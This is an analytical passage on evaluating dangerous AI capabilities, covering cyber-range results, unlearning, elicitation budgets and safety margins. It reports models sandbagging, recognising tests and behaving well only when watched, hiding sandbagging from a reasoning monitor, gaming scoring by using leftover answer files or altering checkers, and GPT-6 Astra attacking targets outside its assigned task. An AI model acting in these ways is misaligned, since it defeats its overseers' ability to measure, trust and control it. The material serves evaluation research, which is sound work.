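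Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a recent case. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far models got in exploiting 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

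On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Refusals don't seem to explain the lower scores. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models. But the assessment reports no fine-tuning, so its results describe K3 as Moonshot offered it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights. K3's weaker results may therefore understate what a group could achieve by training it further. The one attack it completed would still be evidence of its capability, with or without further training.

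In October Moonshot introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company planned to publish the new model's weights too. Whether the reduction lasts depends on whether Moonshot removed the ability or only made it harder to reach.

Earlier attempts to remove knowledge from models have had discouraging results. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two "unlearning" methods, which are meant to delete hazardous knowledge from a trained model. Rephrasing the questions or putting five solved examples in the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data restored almost all the original performance.

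### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When a fine-tuned model passes a test, the training may have taught it the ability, as it clearly did in one of Taylor's experiments. Models played noughts and crosses against a program that always made the same moves. After training on a single winning game, most models won or drew nearly every time, because they could repeat the moves they had seen.

The objection hardly matters when attackers can fine-tune the model themselves, but it does matter for a closed model, which they can only prompt, and for testers who want to know whether a model was holding back.

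Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested which of the two explanations was right. They took facts that an unlearning method was supposed to have removed, trained the model on some of them, and asked it about others that nobody could guess from the first group. This training could not have taught the model those other facts, so any it recovered must still have been in the weights. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. Doshi and Stickland's result with unrelated data supports this conclusion.

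How quickly a model improves during fine-tuning is a weaker clue to whether it already had an ability. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model learning the identifiers that a medical vocabulary assigns to its terms. By the tenth pass through the data, the model had stopped improving on the identifiers it already partly knew, but it was still learning the others through the twentieth. Fast improvement therefore suggests that a model already had part of the ability, though a model might also quickly learn something easy from scratch.

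Deeb and Roger's test works for facts because knowing one identifier or date doesn't help with another. Skills are harder to separate. A model that learns to solve some equations can solve similar ones it has never seen, so success on new problems doesn't prove it had the skill before the training.

To check whether fine-tuning taught a skill or elicited one the model already had, testers can run the same training on a comparable model that they know lacks the skill. If that model improves as much, the training probably taught the skill. The amount of training data is also a clue, since one worked solution is far too little to teach a model to program. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formalizes the distinction between teaching and elicitation.

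### An exercise in catching sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a contest to see whether testers could catch a model that was holding back, or sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, made by training a large Llama model to copy a much smaller one unless a password was present. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on what tasks.

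The passwords were well hidden. One sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and it did well on those when the list of available tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging at the end of each phase.

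| Model | What it was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The scoring rules rewarded extreme figures, so the team was probably less confident than its figures suggested. Even so, it wrote after the first phase that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. It distrusted Yew partly because it expected a model of that apparent size to perform better.

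Prompting misled the team most, because honest models often improved as much as sandbaggers when the prompt changed, even when the new text had nothing to do with the task. Probes, simple detectors trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly pointed to Cedar, but the double negatives also triggered them, so the team didn't trust the probes.

Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden ability. The blue team trained each model it had time for on a single correct solution from a stronger model, Claude, which restored Cedar's full performance. The team didn't get round to training on a hacking exercise, and training Oak on other tasks left its hacking score unchanged, so it wrongly concluded that Oak wasn't sandbagging. After the contest, training Oak on one hacking demonstration raised its score by about 35 points. Training the models not to refuse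 recovered no hidden ability in either sandbagger, because neither had been refusing.

However, a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on the science questions. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain must have come from something else. Oak may have learned something from the demonstration, or become better at using skills that the password did not unlock. The team also kept whichever stage of the training gave the best score, which inflates the measured gain.

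Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on removing possible sandbagging, by fine-tuning on examples of the test task, before trying to detect it. This makes sense for a hazard test, because a tester who recovers the right score doesn't need to know why the old one was too low. But the experiment built both sandbaggers from one base model and used only tasks with clear answers, and the red team had trained the behaviour in directly. A model that deliberately underperformed without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might adapt to the fine-tuning and be harder to fix.

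### Models that recognise a test

Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that leading models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. The effect on a test's results depends on what the test measures.

Testers want a model's best effort in a test of ability, so the score is still valid if the model recognises the test and tries as hard as it can. Recognising the test lowers the score only if the model responds by holding back, and testers can then try to recover the ability by fine-tuning.

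A test of behaviour measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it would sabotage its user's work given the chance. A model that recognises the test may behave well only because it expects to be watched. More elicitation doesn't solve this, because there is no best performance to bring out. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour could make matters worse by teaching the model how to act in tests. A good result is therefore weak evidence if the model recognised the test, even when its ability scores are sound.

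Signs of monitoring can affect ability scores too. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2025) in which Mistral Large was told to do its best on school mathematics problems and then came across a developer's note that gave it a reason to underperform. It underperformed, but its performance fully recovered when the researchers deleted a phrase saying that its answers were being monitored. The experiment tested one model in an artificial setting, and the researchers did not establish why it behaved this way.

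Another way to catch sandbagging is to have a second model, the monitor, read the first one's reasoning. Li and colleagues (2025), whose work the same paper describes, instructed models to sandbag. The monitor approved 2–6% of their successful attempts when the models didn't know about it, and 16–36% when they knew and tried to hide the sandbagging. Trying to hide it often made the models worse at sandbagging.

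### Why behaviour alone sets no upper limit

*What Lies Beyond Perception*, published in October 2026, proves a theorem about every test that looks only at a model's answers. If a model can draw every distinction a weaker model draws, it can give exactly the same answers as the weaker model, and no number of questions will then tell the two apart.

Suppose a judge grades worked solutions but reads only the final answer. A model that also checks the reasoning can ignore what it finds, and the judge can't distinguish it from a model that never checked. A judge who also reads the reasoning can ask for replies that depend on it. But a model that keeps ignoring the reasoning will fail just as the weaker model does, so the judge still can't tell which of them is concealing an ability.

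The theorem shows that such an imitation is possible in principle, but not that any current model can do it. The model would need to know how the weaker one responds, including its mistakes, and be able to reproduce that behaviour. Cedar imitated the smaller model well enough to fool the blue team, but only after the red team had trained it on that model's outputs. Even so, behavioural tests alone can't establish that a model is cooperating, and an inability argument assumes that it is.

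The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning or adding random noise to the weights, because both change the model. Noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it disrupts the ability. Tice and colleagues found that noise raised the scores of models instructed to underperform in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark they tried. Taylor's team got much weaker results with models trained to sandbag. The best score with noise averaged 9% above the original on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% above it on tasks where they were not, a difference too small to rely on.

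Even fine-tuning could fail against a model that resisted it, since the model might perform well when it recognised that it was in training and underperform elsewhere. Reinforcement learning has a further weakness, because it can only reward good answers that the model produces. Greenblatt's team recovered no capability with it from models locked to produce random text, and it could fail in the same way on a model that deliberately never gave a good answer.

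## When hazard tests overstate the danger

Testers who worry about low scores give a model more attempts, try more scaffolds and tune it more. These steps can also push the score above the model's actual ability. Even a model with an accurate score may be of little use to someone who wants to cause harm.

### Leaked answers and faulty scoring

A model that saw the solution to a test task during training may reproduce it without having the skill, much as BERT appeared to understand language by relying on word overlap. If 30 of 100 hacking tasks have published solutions, and a model solves 27 of those and 28 of the other 70, it scores 55% overall but only 40% on the tasks without published solutions.

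OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark whose results OpenAI suspected of contamination. It scored 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws disclosed in the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the consultancy noze. Contamination may explain only part of that 61-point drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Testing an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public would help separate the two explanations. That model can't remember any of the flaws, so a drop in its score would show how much harder the new set is. Transcripts also help, because a model that quotes a known solution word for word, or writes a finished exploit at once where a skilled person would need to debug, is probably remembering.

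Contamination matters less if the attacker only wants to use flaws that are already public. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. A model that recites an old exploit could help in such attacks, but it adds little if the attacker could have found the exploit with a search engine.

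An agent can also score points without doing the task. In an exercise that asks for a hidden string, it might find the string in a log file that the testers forgot to delete, or alter the program that checks the answer. Testers looking for under-elicitation read the transcripts of failed runs, so they will miss this unless they also read the successful ones. In the earlier example of 20 practice break-ins, repairs raised the score from 30% to 50%, above a 40% threshold. If three of the ten successes came from a leftover file, the correct score is 35%, which is below the threshold. One warning sign is an agent that solves a very hard task after failing much easier ones.

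Evaluators shouldn't simply discard a success that a model achieved through a shortcut, because the shortcut may itself be dangerous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An agent that succeeds this way has shown a skill, though not the one the exercise was meant to measure.

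### Overfitted elicitation and lucky runs

Testers usually improve their prompts and scaffolds on practice tasks. If they report the score on those same tasks, it includes gains from fixes that work nowhere else. Suppose tuning raises an agent's score on 20 practice tasks from 30% to 60%, but the tuned agent scores 40% on new tasks of the same difficulty. Only 10 points of the 30-point gain carried over. Overfitting can also make a score too low, since a scaffold full of special rules for the practice tasks may do worse on new ones than a simpler scaffold would. Testers can check for this by also running a less tuned version on the new tasks.

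Picking the best of many noisy results inflates a score even when nobody has tuned anything, as in the earlier example of ten equally good prompts. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30% in each of eight scaffolds, and the testers run it 20 times in each. A typical scaffold will score about 30%, but the best of the eight will score 45% on average, enough to put the model over a 40% threshold.

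More runs shrink the error. With 100 runs per scaffold, the best of the eight would score about 37% on average. The testers are still right to look for the best scaffold, as long as they then rerun it, because an attacker would do the same and the scaffolds may really differ.

Scores also rise when a test gives credit for any correct answer among many submissions. This overstates the danger when an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. Quoting an agent's fastest or cheapest run as if it were typical also overstates the danger, as happened with AISI's latest hacking test.

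### AISI's Zero Energy exercise

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI had deliberately left a weak route in earlier ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range had no planted route, so the models had to find one its designers had not intended.

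The cyber range imitated the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Each agent started without login details on a machine connected to the network. It had to take control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave it no directions beyond that goal. The figures below come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

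| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, describes the fastest run. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median time and cost. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, and that no human attackers took the test.

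A mistake in the router's settings also helped the models. It let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. AISI compares this to an attack in which the intruder already has a foothold inside the network, so the result is weak evidence that the models could have got in from outside.

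Zero Energy had automatic protection software, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given a competent team time to notice something. The omission may have mattered, because in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evading detection, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The later GPT-6.2 Astra may be better at hiding, but Zero Energy did not test that.

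AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary subscriber could do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested and vets people who want broader access.

Much of the result holds despite these caveats. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely (less than a 5% chance) if the true success rate were below about 78%. The router mistake can't have made the exercise easy, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models found their own path through a network that security experts had reviewed. They also built or repaired tools as they went, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Given a foothold in a similar network that nobody is monitoring, either model can probably complete the attack.

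AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's conclusion is weakest on whether the simulated network, Zero Energy, was hardened. It ran without Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. Its software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings could be right if Zero Energy was better defended than earlier test networks but less well defended than the best-protected real ones.

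### Novices in a laboratory

The same problem is greater in biological tests, because someone still has to carry out the model's advice, however good it is. By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those abilities helped beginners do laboratory work.

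The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no protocols or other instruction. Three core tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

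Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance. AI users did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner, and they got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have made success somewhat less likely or much more likely.

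Much of this uncertainty comes from how few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who gave a doubling a 30% chance before the trial, and otherwise expected no effect, should still give it about 22% afterwards.

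The participants may also have got less out of the models than more practised users would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. However, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, which is evidence against the idea that they only needed to ask more questions. The models also caused some of the difficulty by often giving wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps.

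The result applies to models that are now well over a year old. The strongest at the start of the trial included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as state of the art in scientific work. Hong and colleagues add that newer tools designed for biology make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, the kind of work participants got poor help with. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

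### Test scores as evidence of danger

The trial supports critics who think that developers infer too much from what a model does on its own. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that benchmarks leave out the person using the model, and that expert teams probing the model usually stop once it produces something harmful and rarely check what the same person could have done with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to measure uplift, the success rate of people with the model divided by the success rate of people without it. On the core tasks in Hong's trial, that ratio was 0.79.

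They also say that, to judge a null result, evaluators should decide beforehand how much uplift would be dangerous, giving a fivefold increase as an example, and claim safety only if the data rule it out. Hong's trial rules out a fivefold increase on the core tasks, since the upper end of its 95% range is 2.62, but it can't exclude a doubling. A doubling might be tolerable if one novice a year attempts something dangerous, but a serious problem if thousands do.

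Real cyber attacks offer a test of the critics' view. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates while attacks had not risen to match. Two months later the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks. The test scores had therefore been a better warning than the quiet summer suggested, although attackers were still using familiar weaknesses and the tests had emphasised finding new ones. Real-world harm is a useful check on test scores, but it can take months to appear.

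### The cost of a false alarm

The standard reply to the critics is that overstating a danger does less harm than missing one. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this themselves, and recommend lenient statistical corrections for testing many outcomes at once, because strict corrections can hide a real risk. But without any correction, a study that compares 20 independent outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant at the 5% level, even if AI makes no difference to any of them. They therefore ask researchers to report corrected and uncorrected results side by side.

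The reply is convincing when precautions are brief and reversible. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after it restricted internal work on the model. The alarm proved correct, but a false alarm would have set the company back only a few weeks.

Lasting restrictions do more harm. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk. A researcher wrongly placed in that group loses help with legitimate work, such as testing an employer's own systems. Security staff who qualify can apply for a more permissive version, but vetting takes time and some will not bother.

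In security work, a needless restriction can also create danger. Dave Chismon of the NCSC has warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The attackers the NCSC described were using cheap open models and illegal resellers, which a closed model's safeguards don't affect. Restricting the best closed models therefore holds back some defenders and leaves many criminals unaffected. If a needless restriction does three times as much harm as the earlier ten-to-one example assumed, the threshold for adding protections rises from about 9% to about 23%.

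False alarms also reduce trust in the tests. Bowman feared that researchers who kept calling models weak would be ignored when they warned of real harm, and the same can happen to researchers who keep calling harmless models dangerous. Suppose 5% of the models tested are dangerous, and a test catches 95% of those but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. Four out of five of its warnings will be false. A company that has acted on several false warnings will be tempted to raise its threshold, and governments may stop acting on the warnings.

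For the worst outcomes, understating the danger is still a more serious mistake than overstating it. But caution has downsides that a developer has to consider, and a quick second test of an alarming result is usually worthwhile.

### Too low and too high at once

A single evaluation can understate a model's ability and overstate the harm that would follow from it. In Zero Energy, the agents had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The budget was already larger than in most tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so AISI's usual 50-million-token cap would have cut off at least half of its successful runs.

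The same results may overstate the likely damage to real companies, since the test network had no defenders and its router was misconfigured. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which could push the estimate either way because there were fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI plans to separate some of these effects in its next version by starting one set of runs outside the network and another from an existing foothold.

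Hong's trial could also understate or overstate the danger. A novice with better training or a newer model might have got more help than the participants did. But the participants had a stocked laboratory, while someone working in secret would have to obtain materials and set up equipment.

Testers can't treat an overestimate of danger as cancelling out an underestimate of ability, because the two errors concern different quantities. Suppose an agent breaks into an undefended practice network in 60% of runs, but would succeed in 90% with a better scaffold. If an alert security team would stop four out of five of the attacks that succeed with the better scaffold, the success rate would fall to 18%. The measured 60% is 30 points too low as an estimate of ability and 42 points too high as a forecast for a well-defended company. If the testers lower it to allow for defenders, they will badly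 underestimate the risk to companies that nobody is monitoring.

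## How much elicitation is enough

Testers can always try another scaffold, more fine-tuning or ten times as many tokens, so no dangerous-capability evaluation is exhaustive. A developer who waited for one that nobody could improve would never release a model.

Testers can check an elicitation method by hiding an ability in a model, as Greenblatt's team did with passwords, and seeing whether the method recovers it. But Redwood Research points out that a capable model might sandbag this check too. To rule that out, testers would have to elicit the model's ability to sandbag, and they would again need to know whether their elicitation was enough. The check also works only for abilities that someone has already seen the model use, because testers need to know what full recovery looks like.

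Developers and regulators therefore ask narrower questions: whether a particular attacker could get more out of the model than the testers did, whether extra effort still raises the score, how much ability the test might have missed, and whether an earlier result still holds.

### Matching the testers to an attacker

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful AI models must match their elicitation to the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This can mean adjusting the tools, the token budget or the fine-tuning.

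Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. Whether they are an adequate stand-in depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. If the contractors work 40 hours a week for four weeks, they put in 16,000 hours. Ten lone attackers who each spent 20 hours a week on the model for a year would put in about 10,400 hours, probably with less skill.

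The comparison fails if the developer publishes the weights, because the team then has to stand in for everyone who will ever use them. If 50,000 people download the model and spend two hours a week on it, they put in 5.2 million hours in a year, 325 times as many as the contractors. Most of these people mean no harm, but if just one of them finds a better method and posts it online, an attacker can use it. A lone attacker's own skill therefore no longer limits what they can get from the model. Some of the methods will also appear long after the test. Redwood Research accepts that a developer probably can't assemble a team that represents the entire machine-learning research community.

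Giving the testers as much money as the attacker isn't enough, because the attacker can spend it all on a few tasks. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that someone who wants high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a chemical weapon, can use enormous amounts of computation on each. If both sides have $10,000 and the testers run 200 tasks five times each, the testers can spend only $10 per attempt, while the attacker can spend the full amount on one task. To match this attacker, the testers would have to put most of their money into a few tasks that closely resemble the attacker's goal.

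An exact budget makes the attacker easier to specify. Wei and colleagues gave their attacker eight hours on one processor, and they compare this limit with the one in a California bill, later vetoed, that would have covered versions of a model fine-tuned with up to a set amount of computation. They ruled out outside help partly because it would obscure how much of the danger came from the model, but real attackers can ask a stronger model for advice.

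Matching elicitation to the expected attackers works best when the developer keeps the model's weights private and knows roughly who those attackers are. Its main weakness is that the list of attackers may be incomplete. A test matched to amateurs gives little evidence of what a criminal group that nobody thought to include could do with the model.

### Stopping when more effort stops helping

Testers can also increase the effort until the score stops rising. METR (2026) considers a plain score good enough once extra spending barely changes it.

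AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it wants to find by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks with 2 million tokens, 17 with 5 million, 20 with 10 million and still 20 with 20 million. The minimum informative budget is then about 10 million tokens, and a test at 2 million would have missed eight tasks. The testers had to run the test with 20 million tokens to learn that 10 million was enough, which is one reason AISI is also trying to forecast high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets.

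Scores that stop improving as the token budget grows can start improving again if the remaining tasks are long. For example, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that combined it with some short exercises could show no improvement between 10 and 25 million tokens and then improve again with a larger budget. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One doubling of the budget without improvement is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its limit.

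A test's own rules can also cause a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues stopped runs that kept repeating an answer, and this rule ended at least 99.5% of their HealthBench runs. Scores therefore flattened early, and raising the cap would have changed almost nothing. But splitting the budget among ten separate runs still raised the success rate sharply, so the model could do better than the plateau in single runs suggested.

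Feedback can also change where a model's score levels off. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 levelled off before the cap when it got no feedback, but was still improving at the cap when the program told it whether each answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn limits, timeouts and poor scaffolds can also make scores level off early. Testers can look for the cause by changing one rule at a time and reading the transcripts. If the score starts rising again after they lift the turn limit, the limit was responsible. If the score stays flat whatever they change, they have better evidence that the model has reached its own limit, though they have only ruled out the explanations they thought of.

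The point at which scores plateau also shifts as developers learn to use more computation. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by the half-year of their release and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. Scores flattened in every period, which suggests that testers can stop at some point. But scores generally peaked at higher token counts in later periods, so a token budget that was enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's. Because the averages combine different models, they can't show exactly where any one model would level off. Ord also accepts that current methods reach plateaus, but argues that research keeps finding ways past them.

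A precise score can still understate what a model can do. AISI describes an adaptive method that keeps running trials where the result is uncertain and stops when it reaches a chosen level of precision. This saves money, but it doesn't show whether better elicitation would raise the score. After 1,000 runs with a bad scaffold, testers will know very accurately how the model performs with that scaffold, but not how it would perform with a better one.

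### Leaving a safety margin

If testers can't be sure they have found everything a model can do, they can allow for what they may have missed. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires its signatories to include a safety margin. The margin must account for under-elicitation, improvements in the model after the assessment, and safeguards that might fail.

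Suppose a model scores 25% on a set of hacking tasks and the developer's threshold is 50%. The developer estimates the elicitation gap and adds it to the score.

| Assumed elicitation gap | Allowance for later improvements | Estimated accessible capability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | None | 40% | Below the threshold |
| 15 points | 10 points | 50% | At the threshold |
| 30 points | None | 55% | Above the threshold |

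Doubling the assumed gap changes the verdict, even though the model and its measured score stay the same. The verdict depends on whether the gap is smaller than 25 points, which the test has not measured.

Uncertainty about the gap can change the decision even if the best guess stays at 15 points. Suppose the developer thinks the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 points. The average is still 15, but there is a 17% chance that the gap is at least 25 points, which would put the model at or over the threshold. That chance is above the 9% line from the earlier ten-to-one example, so the model needs protections even though the best guess puts it 10 points below the threshold.

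A developer can choose the gap by estimating how many tokens an attacker could use. In the earlier example from AISI, each doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 points. If that rate continued, a gap of 15 points would cover an attacker who could use about seven times as many tokens as the testers, and a gap of 30 points would cover one who could use nearly 50 times as many. This calculation leaves out better scaffolds and fine-tuning, so the developer has to widen the gap to allow for them.

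The assumed gap is the weakest part of the method. Past experiments have found gaps from a few points to more than 50, so a developer that wants to release a model can easily find a precedent for a small gap. The EU code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". It would be harder to adjust the estimate to fit the decision if the developer chose the gap before seeing the score, or if someone outside the company chose it.

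### Testing again as methods improve

A safety margin that was large enough at release may become too small as scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve. Developers can check by repeating the tests. In an early version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind aimed to do this after every sixfold increase in effective computation (training computation, adjusted for better training methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. But even tests repeated on a regular schedule can miss a dangerous ability at first.

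Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this delay. They place danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous an AI system is. Tests for levels that the system hasn't reached always fail. Tests for levels that it has reached may still miss the ability, and a number r, the sensitivity, expresses how good they are at finding it. If r is constant and the system is x units past the threshold, the chance that no test has yet revealed the crossing is

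P(not yet detected) = e^(−r × x)

In the paper's main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI systems become one unit more dangerous at each step. Tests with a sensitivity of 2 detect the crossing half a step late on average. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 detect it about 1.5 steps late on average, and there is an 8% chance that they still haven't detected it when the system reaches the top of the scale. If a step takes four months, the average delays are two months and about six months.

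Missing tests for higher levels make this much worse. When Bova and colleagues reduced the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, to represent a lack of good tests for the worst dangers, the chance of missing the threshold crossing rose to about 10% for the better testers and 40% for the others. When they also moved the threshold above the point where the good tests ended, it rose past 80% for both. They recommend dividing the money between tests near the current level of ability, which can show models approaching the threshold, and tests for more severe dangers, which help testers prepare for a jump.

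The same formula gives the safety margin needed. On average, the estimate is about 1/r units too low, which is half a unit for the better tests and two units for the weaker ones. For a 95% chance of covering the shortfall, the margin has to be about 3/r, which is 1.5 units for the better tests and 6 for the weaker ones. Six units is more than the distance from zero to the threshold, so the weaker tests could never show that a system was safely below it.

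Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they found it hard to work out the sensitivity of real evaluations. They also assume that the tests get new chances to detect a system as it becomes more dangerous. But if testers use the same faulty scaffold every time, they may keep failing for the same reason, and the delay could be far longer than the formula predicts. Repeated tests are more useful when the testers or their methods change. The EU code encourages this by requiring companies to give outside evaluators access after release, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

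Repeating a test protects people only if the developer can act on the result. Suppose a better scaffold pushes a model over a threshold in March and the testers notice in May. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it, as the EU code envisages, and the danger lasts about two months. If the weights are public, the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. The code mentions holding back the weights at first as one possible safeguard, which would give testers time to look for problems while the developer can still withdraw the model.

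Tests of closed models can also give defenders early warning of what downloadable (open-weight) models will soon be able to do. In July 2026 AISI reported that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If testers took six months to notice a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders would lose most or all of that warning time.

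### Cheap tests for weak models

Large budgets, fine-tuning and repeated tests are expensive, and they seem wasteful for a model that can barely write a working program. If the model is far below the threshold, even a large elicitation gap won't change the evaluation's conclusion. The EU code similarly allows less advanced methods where they can conclusively rule out the risk.

Weak elicitation is enough only if the model falls short of the danger threshold by more than better elicitation could plausibly add. A low score alone can't show that, as GPT-4 Turbo's results with Naptime made clear. Testers who rely on weak elicitation should therefore at least provide basic tools and let the model reason. They can also test easier versions of the dangerous task, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. If a model with a decent scaffold can't solve beginners' hacking exercises, it is unlikely to break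 into a defended network, provided that any model able to break in could also solve the exercises.

Ability must also not jump from far below the threshold to above it between two tests. Developers can guard against this by treating success on the easy tasks as a tripwire for the full evaluation. The tripwire has to be low enough that a model will cross it well before it becomes dangerous. If the full evaluation isn't ready when the model crosses it, the developer has to pause until it is. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so a developer that starts building its hardest test only at that point may have to pause for a long time.

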